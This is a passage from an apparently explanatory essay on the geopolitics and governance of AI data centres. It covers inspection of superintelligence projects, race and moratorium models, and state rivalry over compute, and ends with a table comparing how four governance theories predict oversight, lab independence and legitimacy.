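The two researchers answer that inspection could change these beliefs. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so each side could check that the other had not started one. This is doubtful for today's sites, because the same chips can serve a chatbot or train a new frontier model. Satellites can find a gigawatt campus, but inspectors would also need to know which jobs were running. Security rules that hide a site's customers and workloads would make such inspections harder to arrange.

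In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a more immediate danger, that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Rivalry between states could also put data centres at risk even if nobody believes in superintelligence. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how a state that feels threatened can expand its own AI capacity or damage its rival's by targeting resources such as chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. The paper's diagram shows which pressures reinforce each other, but it has no numbers yet, so it cannot show how fast a contest would escalate.

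The Trump administration wants to be first, and so far it has mostly sided with those who expect rivals to build anyway. No state is known to have attacked a frontier training site to stop a race. Iran struck Amazon's data centres as part of a war already under way.

### The predictions compared

| Theory | Subject | Prediction | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation | Oversight | Moves to the executive and security agencies | Partly borne out; courts and state permits still apply |
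| | Lab independence | Officials can treat a refusal as a threat | Borne out by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |
| | Legitimacy | Depends on which audience accepts the threat | Borne out at Stratos, where the board agreed and voters rebelled |
| Public utility | Oversight | Open rules on access and price | Borne out for telephones; untested for compute |
| | Lab independence | Protects labs from cloud companies, but limits their choice of customers | Untested |
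| | Legitimacy | Grows when companies owe the public something | Some support from polls on binding electricity pledges |
| Centralisation | Oversight | One chain of command, with fewer outside critics | Untested for AI; the Manhattan Project largely escaped outside scrutiny |
| | Lab independence | Labs join a national effort | Not borne out by late 2026, though contracts have grown |
| | Legitimacy | Elected control for Aschenbrenner; danger of a coup for Forethought | Untested |
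| Rivalry | Oversight | Haste and secrecy weaken it | Borne out at Hanford; partly visible in AI policy |
| | Lab independence | States draw labs into the contest | Partly borne out by military contracts |
| | Legitimacy | A secret project undermines the democracy it defends | Untested |

A law creating an AI sector would test some of these predictions. If Congress made cloud companies serve every lab at published prices, the sector would resemble a utility. If Congress let an agency decide in private which labs could use a site, the agency would gain much of the control that Aschenbrenner expects the government to have, without a merger or a government takeover.
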